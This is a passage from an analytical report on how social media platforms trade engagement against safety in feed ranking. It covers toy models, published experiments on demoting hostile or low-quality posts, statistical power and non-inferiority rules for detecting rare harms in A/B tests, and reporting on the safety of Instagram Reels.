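The groups have to be very large because the first step changes time spent by only 0.3 per cent. The curve describes one penalty based on one classifier, and a better classifier could let the company avoid the same harm with a smaller loss of time spent.

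Drawing the same curve for retention is much harder. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. A company that uses experiments to find the weights that maximise retention needs so many large, long tests that it can try only a few combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but they mix the effect of the ranking with differences between people who use the app in different ways. The participants reached no consensus on how to find these weights.

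### Why the first reductions can be cheap

In the invented table, the engagement loss starts near zero and rises as the safety weight increases. We can generally expect this from a feed that has been ranking purely by engagement. Engagement is already at its maximum, where a smooth curve is flat, so a small safety weight reduces it very little.

A simple model shows how flat. Suppose engagement and harm both follow a normal distribution across posts, with a correlation of ρ, and measure each in standard deviations from the average post. The system ranks posts by engagement minus λ times harm and shows the top 1 per cent. The posts it shows then have these averages:

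engagement = k(1 − λρ) / √(1 − 2λρ + λ²)

harm = k(ρ − λ) / √(1 − 2λρ + λ²)

Here k is 2.67, the average of the top 1 per cent of a normal distribution. With ρ = 0.3, so that engaging posts are somewhat more harmful than others, the formulas give:

| λ | Engagement, as a share of the maximum | Harm of the average post shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 98.0% | 0.28 |
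| 0.3 | 95.4% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 87.2% | −0.55 |
| 1 | 59.2% | −1.58 |

A feed can reduce its harm from well above average to average while losing less than 5 per cent of its engagement, and the first third of that reduction loses only half a per cent. Many posts near the top of the ranking are almost equally engaging but differ a lot in harm, so the system can first swap harmful posts for safer ones with little loss of engagement. Further reductions require replacing posts with much less engaging ones. When the harm penalty λ is small, doubling it roughly doubles the harm avoided and quadruples the engagement lost.

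This argument is weaker for a company that already penalises harm, as the large platforms do. Any further reduction in harm starts from the company's current λ, where the curve is no longer flat. The argument also assumes a normal distribution for convenience. If a few posts are extremely engaging and extremely harmful, as in the thick-tailed cases discussed earlier, they have no close substitutes, and removing them substantially reduces engagement from the start.

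### Two views of the trade-off

One view is that companies benefit from engagement and that safety measures reduce it. Companies rank by engagement because tests repeatedly show that people then use the product more, and posts that frighten or provoke are often very engaging. Some people who have worked on ranking add that abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics attract clicks and also bring users back, so demoting them lowers retention too. People can hold this view and still respect users. Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organisers, told Tech Policy Press that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

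Many practitioners think that companies want retention and that engagement is a flawed guide to it. For example, a misleading headline gets clicks but disappoints readers. Participants in the workshop generally believed that many quality signals, such as clickbait or spam scores, raise long-term retention when a company uses them in ranking. Many had also found that engaging posts were of lower quality, particularly on politics and health.

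The same kind of model shows when each view is right. Let ρₑ be the correlation between a post's engagement and its effect on retention, ρₕ the correlation between its harm and its effect on retention, and γ the correlation between engagement and harm. If all three quantities are normally distributed, the ranking that maximises retention gives harm a weight with the same sign as

ρₕ − γρₑ

Suppose ρₑ is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, so that γρₑ is 0.15. For clickbait that drives people away, ρₕ might be −0.1. Then ρₕ − γρₑ is −0.25, and a penalty raises retention. If ρₕ is 0.1, the difference is −0.05. Harmful posts are then associated with slightly higher retention, but their engagement scores overstate how much they help, so some penalty still raises retention. If ρₕ is 0.3, as it might be for furious political posts, the difference is 0.15, and any penalty lowers retention.

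So both views can be correct about different posts. A company has to infer ρₕ from experiments, because nobody directly observes what one post does to a person's habits over the following year.

### Feeds without engagement ranking

The largest measured losses collected by Cunningham and colleagues come from tests in which companies replaced engagement ranking with something close to newest-first order. In a 2018 test, time spent on Facebook had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In experiments during the 2020 US election, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months (Guess and colleagues, 2023). Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

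The tests randomised real users on the companies' own systems, and together they are strong evidence that engagement ranking increases use. Practitioners complain that short tests exaggerate the losses from prioritising quality, but the 2018 result shows that a short test can also understate a loss.

But these experiments don't measure how much engagement a platform loses by making its feed safer, because the chronological feeds dropped some or all of the ordinary feeds' quality terms along with the engagement predictions. In 2020 the chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. On Twitter, people with the chronological feed saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8 per cent higher. On those measures, the chronological feeds were less safe, and people also used them less. The 20 per cent loss in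 engagement is therefore a poor reason for a company not to demote harmful posts, because the experiments tested a different change.

### Losses that reverse

Practitioners can cite two cases in which the effect on engagement reversed over time. In one, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, called the minimal integrity holdout. A holdout normally keeps some users on an older system for a long time to reveal slow effects, but this group went without protections that everyone else had. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

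A team deciding after one month would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity, and might have removed them. The result strongly supports the second view, though the evidence comes from leaked documents and a journalist's book, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the later fall. The terms that mattered most concerned clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. People resent both once they have clicked, so the result doesn't show whether demoting posts they enjoy would also benefit the company in the long run.

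The other case is YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. In the account that Cunningham and colleagues cite, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. YouTube's own account, mentioned earlier, gives 0.5 per cent as the size of the eventual rise. Watch time eventually rose in both accounts, but the 0.5 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the gain because they disagree on what it measures.

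### What people engage with and what they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested on Twitter whether engagement is a good measure of what people want. If it were, demoting engaging posts would always make the feed worse for them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated both sets without knowing which feed each tweet came from.

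The ranked feed contained more anger than the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. It also made readers angrier. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, readers rated the ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower.

So Twitter was apparently filling part of the feed with posts that people engaged with but didn't want. One cause may be that people reply to posts they disagree with. The study of 715 X users described earlier, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, proposes this but leaves a causal test to future work.

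Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected. This feed had less anger, less partisanship and less hostility towards the reader's own side than the ranked feed, but about as much hostility towards the other side.

The study shows that a less angry feed can match people's wishes better, but not whether it would keep them on the platform, because nobody used the third feed. That feed also drew on a very small pool of posts, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

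An experiment on Bluesky, another social network, had similar results with a feed that people actually used. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed limiting the influence of extreme posts reduced exposure to toxic content, and that after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than people with an engagement-ranked feed did. The engagement-ranked feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Enjoyment is again a hopeful sign for retention, but it isn't a measure of it.

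### Demoting hostile politics on X

Outside researchers can rarely change a platform's ranking because, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out, real-world experiments generally need the platform's cooperation, and companies seldom give it. A browser extension avoids the need for cooperation by intercepting the feed and rearranging it before it reaches the user's screen.

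*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used this method on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. After leaving all feeds unchanged for three days, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for seven days. Of the 727 participants, those with the changed feed saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than the others.

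Participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). They also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed. In a parallel experiment on 529 people, adding hostile posts cooled feelings towards the other party by 2.5 degrees.

The effect on engagement is less clear. In the 2024 preprint, people with the changed feed visited X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group, and liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent. None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues concluded that any effect was likely to be small. But a 2.6 per cent drop in visits would alarm a product team if it were real, and a study designed to detect a two-degree change in warmth can't distinguish a drop of that size from zero.

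ScienceBlog reports that, in the version published in *Science* in 2025, people in the reduced-exposure group spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The Decoder also reports less time and fewer likes. The higher rates deserve little weight because the rate of likes was lower in the preprint, but a platform making a similar change should plan for people to spend less time on it.

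This study could not measure retention because its design can't show whether people would have chosen to come back. Piccardi and colleagues paid people to take part, told them to use X daily, reminded them by email and excluded those who had loaded the feed fewer than ten times.

In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds more widely, a platform may lose less engagement by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones than by replacing them with the next posts in the ranking.

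### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger experiment with the same technique. They chose five alternative ranking systems, three of them through a competition, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these or to the ordinary feeds. A single extension changed each person's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers. The study ran for about six months around the 2024 US election.

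| Ranker | Change to the feed | Significant fall in polarisation | Time on Facebook and Reddit | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No | Lower | Higher |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks and outrage | Yes | Lower | Higher |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No | Lower | Higher |
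| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | No | No clear change | Lower |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | Yes | Lower | Higher |

The table shows the direction of each ranker's estimated effect on time, though some of these estimates were not significant. In a preplanned analysis combining all five rankers, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

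The researchers preregistered ten outcomes and reported significant effects on three: polarisation, time on the platforms and people's experiences there. Those experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy between groups or support for partisan violence. Most of the decline in people's experiences came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts people didn't follow. The ranker that ranked toxic posts lower reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experiences, so it looks like the best of the five.

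Stray and colleagues conclude from the rise on X that not every platform has to trade what is good for society against what is good for business. They may be right, in which case X could become less polarising and more used at once. But all three feeds changed together, so some people may have moved to X from Facebook and Reddit. A company changing only its own feed couldn't count on gaining its rivals' users in the same way. People could also have switched to their phones, where the extension had no effect and recorded nothing.

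In a post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team argues that lowering polarisation doesn't necessarily reduce engagement. That qualified claim fits the data better than the phrase "without Sacrificing Engagement" in the paper's subtitle, because users spent less time on Facebook under four of the five rankers and less time on X under the fifth.

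The participants were also a selected group. About 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which supports the comparison between them, but the people who stayed may still not be typical. Stray and colleagues consider six months long enough for people to adjust, since industry experience suggests that this takes about three. There is some reason for doubt, because the result of Facebook's holdout had reversed when the company checked after two years.

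An extension can't show what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed. Writers and politicians might produce fewer hostile posts if these stopped spreading, which would reduce both the harm and the engagement and retention lost by demoting them. But users who miss those posts might leave for a rival that still promotes them. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their extension did, but it could raise or lower retention.

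### Asking people whether they would come back

Retention is slow to measure, so a company can instead ask users whether they expect to return. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that researchers at Meta ran on a large platform's video feed. Right after a video, the researchers asked some users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries.

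Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Answers to two standard questions, whether the video was worth the user's time and whether it matched the user's interests, did not improve it significantly. The researchers then trained a model to predict how any user would answer about any video. Videos with an estimated probability of a favourable answer above 0.76 got a fixed bonus in the ranking. Those below 0.38 got a penalty that grew as the probability fell, and the rest kept their scores.

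In a 14-day A/B test on the live platform, several measures improved together.

| Metric | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The paper's table labels these figures as percentages, but its text calls them percentage points. If they are percentages, the change in sessions is three extra visits per 10,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.6 that only just excludes zero. On a platform with a billion visits a day, that would be about 300,000 extra visits a day.

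This is better evidence on retention than the browser studies offer, because the users were on their normal feeds and nobody had told them to come back. It also fills a gap in the public evidence. In 2024 several platforms told the workshop that some survey-based models were associated with higher long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Two weeks is a short time, though, and Bakhshi and colleagues accept that their results don't establish longer-term value. Companies are also freer to publish successes than failures, so outsiders can't tell how many similar signals Meta tried and dropped.

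Bakhshi and colleagues go too far in claiming that this kind of optimisation can resolve long-standing conflicts between growth and responsibility. Their safety metrics were mostly complaints, and as explained earlier, complaints can fall without any drop in harm. A user with an eating disorder might well answer that she is very likely to return for more crash-diet videos, and the system would then give those videos a bonus.

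Survey signals can reduce some harms if users recognise the problem and mind it. According to Facebook documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent in a 15-day test in 2020. Facebook later tested a model that predicted which posts people would dislike, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

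### Harms that retention doesn't register

Scams, spam and clickbait are the harms that companies have the best commercial reason to reduce, because victims eventually notice and use the product less. The trade-off between safety and engagement is mostly short-term here, and a long enough test will show the gain from demoting such content. A company that refuses to do so is probably misjudging its own interests.

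When use is compulsive, a fall in time spent can be the intended benefit. Suppose a change reduces a teenager's use from 120 to 100 minutes a day, and 15 of the lost minutes were after midnight. The frontier described above would show a loss of 20 minutes, although most of them are the benefit. Retention has the same problem, since someone who can't stop also comes back every day. That weakens the argument that people who return for years must be getting something out of the product. For this harm, a company needs to stop counting every lost minute as a loss and measure something else, such as late-night use or whether people wish they had stopped earlier.

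General well-being is unsuitable as the measure of harm because ranking changes barely affect it. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between those who had the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and those who had been kept off it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that typical effects on such broad outcomes are below 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Platforms at the workshop had more success with narrow targets, such as unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

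Averages can hide harm to a small group, but a company could also protect such a group with little effect on average engagement. Suppose 5 per cent of users are vulnerable to diet videos, and a stricter ranking for these users lowers their time on the app by 4 per cent. If they use the app as much as everyone else, total time falls by 0.2 per cent. If they use it twice as much, it falls by just under 0.4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues mention research on a YouTube recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5 per cent of users who saw the most of it, instead of for the average user.

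Harm to third parties has the weakest connection to retention, since the people harmed may not use the app. Surveying users doesn't help much either, as shown by the feed that Milli and colleagues built from what users said they wanted. If posts that harm third parties bring users back often enough, ρₕ − γρₑ is positive, and demoting those posts loses the company users in the long run as well as the short run. A longer test will then only measure that loss more precisely, and a company that rejects any change that lowers retention won't demote the posts.

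## Testing a change for harm and deciding whether to launch it

A company that will never accept a loss of retention gains little from testing for harm, because the result can't change its decisions. For any other company the test matters a lot, but the usual A/B test is much better at detecting a small gain in time spent than a small rise in a rare harm. The size of this gap depends partly on how the company counts harm.

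### Measuring harm on a live platform

Prevalence is the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules. The company can estimate it by sampling views at random and having reviewers judge the posts, so the estimate includes harmful posts that viewers enjoyed or never thought to report.

But prevalence counts only content that breaks the platform's rules. Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015, and returned in 2019 for two years as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Béjar, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, says that during his first period at the company, well over 90 per cent of the problems people reported broke no company policy. It also says that in half of the cases teenagers flagged as the most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. For example, a photograph of a party can be cruel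 if it shows everyone in the class except one person.

Prevalence is also a share of views, so it can be low even when many people see harmful posts. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 views are harmful and a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. If every view carries the same risk, her chance of seeing at least one harmful post in a week is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. The company could truthfully report a prevalence of 0.05 per cent while about two in five such teenagers saw something harmful each week.

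A survey can measure what happened to people, including in places that prevalence doesn't cover. In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers ran one called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. It asked almost 240,000 users about bad experiences, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate of documents that Meta disclosed to US states. Each person answered questions about five of 22 kinds of bad experience, chosen at random. Those who had had one in the past seven days then answered further questions, such as where it had happened and whether they knew the person responsible.

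About 52 per cent had at least one of their five experiences in the past week. The figure was 54 per cent for 13- to 15-year-olds and 31 per cent for people aged 45 and over. Among users who had received unwanted sexual advances, 69 per cent said it happened in direct messages, and 94 per cent said the sender was a stranger.

Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other senior leaders about such findings in October 2021. By his account, he told them that 51 per cent of users had a bad experience in a given week, that 1 per cent of those users reported the content, and that 2 per cent of those who reported it got it taken down. Of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report the content and about 100 would get it removed.

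The 22 experiences included seeing too many advertisements and having the app crash, so the 52 per cent is not a measure of serious harm. But each person answered about only five of them, so the share who had any of the 22 must have been higher. Some early figures were also too high. Béjar's first data suggested that 24.4 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and the researchers later revised this to 13 per cent, or about one child in eight. His initial figure for being bullied, 21.8 per cent, also exceeds the survey's later results, which were 14.4 per cent for boys of that age and 8.6 per cent for girls.

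Meta answered that survey results and prevalence measure different things. In The Hill's *Former Meta staffer's allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill*, its spokesman Andy Stone says that the two are not in conflict, and the calculation above supports him. The calculation also shows why the ratio between them means little. IBTimes UK's *Meta Under Fire After Whistleblower Claims* reports Béjar's claim that some bad experiences were up to 100 times as common as Meta's public figures indicated. In the example of the teenager, the ratio between 39 and 0.05 per cent is nearly 800, although neither number is wrong. But parents who read only that prevalence is 0.05 per cent would greatly underestimate their child's chance of seeing something harmful.

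User reports are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread. If only one affected user in a hundred reports, a small change in people's willingness to report can hide a large change in harm. The design of the form also affects how many reports are completed. According to Béjar, only 11 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds finished an early version of a tool for dealing with bullying and harassment. After his team reworked it with teenagers' help, 82 per cent finished, although it had more steps. On a chart of completed reports, this improvement would look like a surge in bullying. To judge whether the tool worked, his team came to prefer asking, "Did you get help with what you needed?"

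To look for problems that affect only a small group of users, staff or outside researchers can set up test accounts and record what the feed recommends. One account might pose as a 14-year-old and pause on every diet video. Before a launch, they can run some accounts on the old system and some on the new. If the feed fills up with crash diets on 20 per cent of the old accounts and 30 per cent of the new ones, a few hundred accounts on each system are enough to detect the difference. But test accounts have no friends to send them things, and they can't show how many real teenagers behave as the researchers assumed or whether the videos hurt anyone.

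### Why ordinary tests favour performance

Two random groups of users will differ a little even if the change does nothing, so a test has to be large enough for a real effect to stand out. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × variance / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the test should detect, and the variance (the standard deviation squared) measures how much users differ from one another. The 16 comes from the convention that a test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

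Suppose users spend an average of 40 minutes a day in the app, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. To detect a gain of 0.5 per cent, or 0.2 minutes, a team needs 16 × 1,600 / 0.04 = 640,000 users in each group, which is manageable for a large platform.

Suppose a serious harm affects 1 user in 10,000 during the test, and the change raises that rate by 10 per cent. The variance of a rare event is about equal to its rate, here 0.0001, and δ is 0.00001. The test needs 16 × 0.0001 / 0.00001² = 16 million users in each group. The table gives the numbers for other effects.

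| Effect that the test should detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Time spent rises by 0.5% | 640,000 |
| The rare harm rises by 50% | 640,000 |
| The rare harm rises by 10% | 16 million |
| The rare harm rises by 0.5% | 6.4 billion |

A test designed around time spent can therefore detect the rare harm reliably only if the harm rises by about half. If it rises by 10 per cent, the team can expect about 64 cases in one group and 70 in the other, and fewer than one in ten such tests would find a significant difference. The team will probably report, accurately, that time spent went up and that there was "no significant effect on harm", but the second finding is almost no evidence against a rise of this size.

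No test could detect a 0.5 per cent rise in this harm, because the two groups together would need more people than there are on Earth. But if a company launches fifty changes that each raise the harm by 0.5 per cent, the total increase is 1.005⁵⁰ − 1, or about 28 per cent.

That is close to a worst case because it assumes every change increases harm. If thirty of the fifty raised harm by 0.5 per cent and twenty lowered it by as much, the total increase would be only about 5 per cent. But there is reason to expect more increases than decreases, because the company picks changes that raise engagement. Where borderline posts are unusually engaging, many of those changes will work partly by showing more of them.

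Measuring prevalence instead of injuries helps, but it still requires a large sample. To detect a rise from 5 to 5.5 harmful views in 10,000, reviewers would have to label about 3.2 million views from each group. A company that can't label that many has to rely on a classifier, and a change to the ranking may promote the kinds of harmful posts that the classifier misses.

A more practical approach is to measure something more common that leads to the harm. Suppose 1 user in 100 sees ten or more crash-diet videos on at least one day of the test. The company can detect a 10 per cent rise in that share with about 160,000 users in each group. The metric is useful only if it predicts real harm, so the company needs to check this with separate research, such as surveys of those users.

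### Shifting the burden of proof

Many of these failures depend on what the company does when a result is unclear. The first remedy is for the company to set guardrail metrics and launch a change only if it worsens none of them by more than a set margin. For example, it might reject any change that raises views of harmful content by more than 2 per cent.

The company can apply the guardrail in two ways. It can launch a change unless the test shows that harm has risen, or it can launch only if the test shows that any rise is smaller than the margin. The second approach is called a non-inferiority test. Researchers also use it in drug trials to show that a new treatment isn't worse than the old one by more than an agreed amount. The company checks that the upper end of the confidence interval, roughly the largest rise that fits the data, is below the margin.

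| Change in harmful views, with 95% interval | Launch unless harm has clearly risen | Launch only if any rise is clearly below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| +1% (−3% to +5%) | Launch | Don't launch |
| 0% (−1.5% to +1.5%) | Launch | Launch |
| +1% (+0.4% to +1.6%) | Don't launch | Launch |
| +4% (+1% to +7%) | Don't launch | Don't launch |

In the first row, the test was too small to rule out a rise of 5 per cent, so the change would pass an ordinary test but fail a non-inferiority test. Under the ordinary rule, a team that runs a shorter test or labels fewer posts gets a wider interval, which makes a harmful change more likely to launch. Under the non-inferiority rule, poor measurement delays the team's own launch, so a team trying to increase time spent has a reason to fund good safety data.

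This rule could stop nearly every change, because few companies could test each one on enough users. The number needed follows the same formula as before, with the margin in place of δ. To show that a harmless change raises the 1-in-10,000 harm by less than 10 per cent, the team would again need 16 million users in each group. Companies can reserve the strictest tests for changes that could plausibly do harm, such as new ranking weights or new kinds of recommendation, and launch others, such as a change of font, without them. They can also apply the rule to a common precursor of the harm, such as heavy exposure to diet videos.

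The third row of the table shows a different weakness. The test shows that the change is slightly harmful, but the rule lets it launch because the rise in harmful views is within the margin. If the margin were 2 per cent and fifty changes each used all of it, harmful views would rise by 169 per cent. The company therefore needs a limit on the total rise as well as a margin for each change.

### Testing fifty changes together

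Effects too small to detect one at a time may be easy to detect in combination. Suppose a company gives one random group of users all fifty of the year's changes and another group none. If the changes together have raised the rare harm by 28 per cent, about 2 million users in each group are enough to detect the increase. On a platform with 2 billion users, each group would be one user in a thousand.

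Averaging the results of the fifty separate tests is a much weaker method, because the small effects add up only when the groups differ by all fifty changes at once. With 640,000 users in each group, the separate tests would have 32 million users on each side in total, but they could reliably detect only an average rise of about 7 per cent per change.

A combined test doesn't show which changes caused a rise in harm. The company can withdraw half of them and see whether harm falls, but half the changes would account for a rise of only about 13 per cent, and detecting that requires about 9 million users in each group. A smaller platform will quickly run out of users and may have to withdraw the changes that look most suspicious on other grounds, such as those that gave test accounts worse recommendations.

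If the company leaves the second group on the old system for many months, that group becomes a holdout. The company should check the results more than once, because the results of Facebook's minimal integrity holdout reversed between the first month and the second year.

Instagram put many of the BEEF questions to a holdout group of users who hadn't received the changes that its well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Compared with this group, users who had the changes reported fewer disturbing violent images and less difficulty posting, but more worry about how Instagram might use their data. The researchers reported no other significant differences. They had designed the survey to detect differences of one percentage point, which is coarse for this purpose. If 10 per cent of users have a certain bad experience each week, a change that prevents it for one in twenty of them lowers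 the figure by only half a point, and the survey would probably miss it.

A holdout can also harm the people in it if it leaves them without new protections. The company can avoid most of this harm by giving everyone the safety fixes immediately and withholding only the changes it made to raise performance. It can then compare the two groups to estimate how much harm those changes have added.

Like any A/B test, a holdout cannot detect harms that reach both groups, such as angrier posts by politicians. To look for such effects, a company can launch the change in a few countries first and compare them with others. That evidence is weaker because countries differ in many ways, but it may be the best available for some harms.

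### A launch rule and someone to enforce it

A team that looks at the results before deciding what counts as a failure can explain away almost any bad result. If it tracks twenty independent safety metrics, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64 per cent chance of setting off at least one. Staff get used to false alarms, which gives them a plausible excuse for ignoring a real one. Stopping a test early also makes harm easier to miss, because the gain in time spent may be clear within a week, when the test has hardly any data on harm.

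So the company should fix the rule before the test begins. One possible version looks like this:

1. The team writes down what it is changing, which harms the change could plausibly increase, and which of those harms it can't measure.
2. It chooses one performance metric and a few safety metrics, sets a margin for each safety metric, and calculates how many users and weeks the test needs.
3. Staff try the new version on test accounts that imitate vulnerable users.
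4. The change launches only if the test shows that every safety metric is within its margin. If a result is unclear, the team extends the test by an amount it set in advance, or drops the change.
5. Every six months, the company compares the holdout with everyone else. If harm has risen by more than the total it allows, launches stop until it has withdrawn enough changes.
6. Anyone who overrides the rule signs a written explanation, which goes to the board.

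The numbers in steps 2 and 5 are value judgements that can't be derived from statistics. For example, a 2 per cent margin may be reasonable for clickbait but indefensible for sexual approaches to children.

Changes meant to improve safety need a different rule, because few would pass if they also had to raise performance. Facebook staff ran into this problem when they wanted to remove the downstream term from the company's formula. It makes more sense to require evidence that a change reduces harm, and to decide beforehand how much performance the company is willing to lose in return.

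A written rule is of little use if applying it costs staff money. The multitask model described earlier suggests that staff whose bonuses depend on how much time users spend will neglect work that lowers it. The pay and promotion of the person who approves launches should therefore not depend on the performance metric, and that person should have direct access to the data and the authority to refuse a launch. A reviewer who gets no credit for good launches may block too many, so it is reasonable to let teams appeal, as long as the appeal and the decision are in writing.

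### The launch of Instagram Reels

In 2020 Instagram launched Reels, a feed of short videos, in response to TikTok's success. A BBC investigation from March 2026, whose text MyJoyOnline republished, describes what happened to safety around that time and later. It draws on more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, some of whom also provided internal documents. The documents are the stronger evidence because Meta's own staff wrote them for colleagues.

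The most specific comparison is between comments on Reels and comments on posts in Instagram's main feed. Bullying and harassment were 75 per cent more prevalent on Reels, hate speech 19 per cent and violence or incitement 7 per cent. If Meta had set a guardrail of 10 per cent above the main feed, Reels would have passed only on violence or incitement, before allowing for uncertainty.

The BBC's account of the comparison doesn't give the underlying rates, and a rise of 75 per cent might mean going from 4 to 7 in 10,000 comments or from 4 to 7 in 100. The comparison also wasn't a randomised test. Reels may have attracted different users, or shown people more posts by strangers, and people are ruder to strangers. A better test would have given Reels to randomly chosen users and compared all the abuse they received on Instagram with what other users received. But the finding was a reason for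 Meta to run such a test and to strengthen moderation in the meantime.

According to another internal study, Facebook's algorithm offered creators a way to maximise profits at the expense of their audience's well-being, and the financial incentives didn't appear to match the company's mission. According to a further passage, people engage more with content that outrages them, and the algorithms then "presume that users like that content and want more of it". These documents show that people inside the company understood the problem, but not which executives read them or what those executives decided.

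The BBC's account of the decisions relies on former employees. Matt Motyl, a senior researcher who worked on ranking experiments between 2019 and 2023, says that Meta launched Reels without sufficient safeguards and moved as fast as it could. He also says that safety staff needed the agreement of the teams in charge of Reels to introduce a protective feature, and that those teams had "incentives to not let those products launch because toxic stuff gets more engagement". If he is right, people responsible for growth could veto safety measures, which is the opposite of independent review.

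A former senior employee told the BBC that Meta put 700 staff into expanding Reels while refusing safety teams two child protection specialists and ten people for election integrity. Brandon Silverman, whose company CrowdTangle Facebook had bought in 2016, remembers safety teams struggling to get approval for small numbers of staff while another team announced that it had just got 700 for Reels. The BBC doesn't cite a staffing document, and the figures leave out how many people already worked on safety, so they are better evidence of Meta's priorities at the time than of its total effort on safety.

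The most serious claim comes from a former engineer whom the BBC calls Tim. His team had been working to reduce borderline content, such as misogynistic posts and conspiracy theories. Tim says the company then stopped limiting borderline content that users were engaging with, because it was losing to TikTok and worried about its share price. He recalls people asking, "Where can we get like 2%, 3% revenue for the next quarter?" He attributes the decision to a senior vice-president who, he believes, reported directly to Zuckerberg.

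This is one anonymous person's account, and the BBC describes no document that confirms the order. It fits the race model described earlier, though, in which a company loses more by being cautious when a rival is close. If the account is accurate, better statistics would not have helped, because the company already knew what kind of content it would be admitting. Only someone the vice-president couldn't overrule, or a rule requiring the decision to go to the board in writing, would have made a difference.

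Meta denies the whistleblowers' claims. It told the BBC that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong", and that it has strict policies, has invested heavily in safety over the past decade and has introduced accounts with built-in protections for teenagers. The denial covers only deliberate amplification, whereas most of the documents describe a company increasing harm unintentionally, by pursuing engagement and failing to test for the consequences. Only Tim's account directly contradicts Meta's statement.

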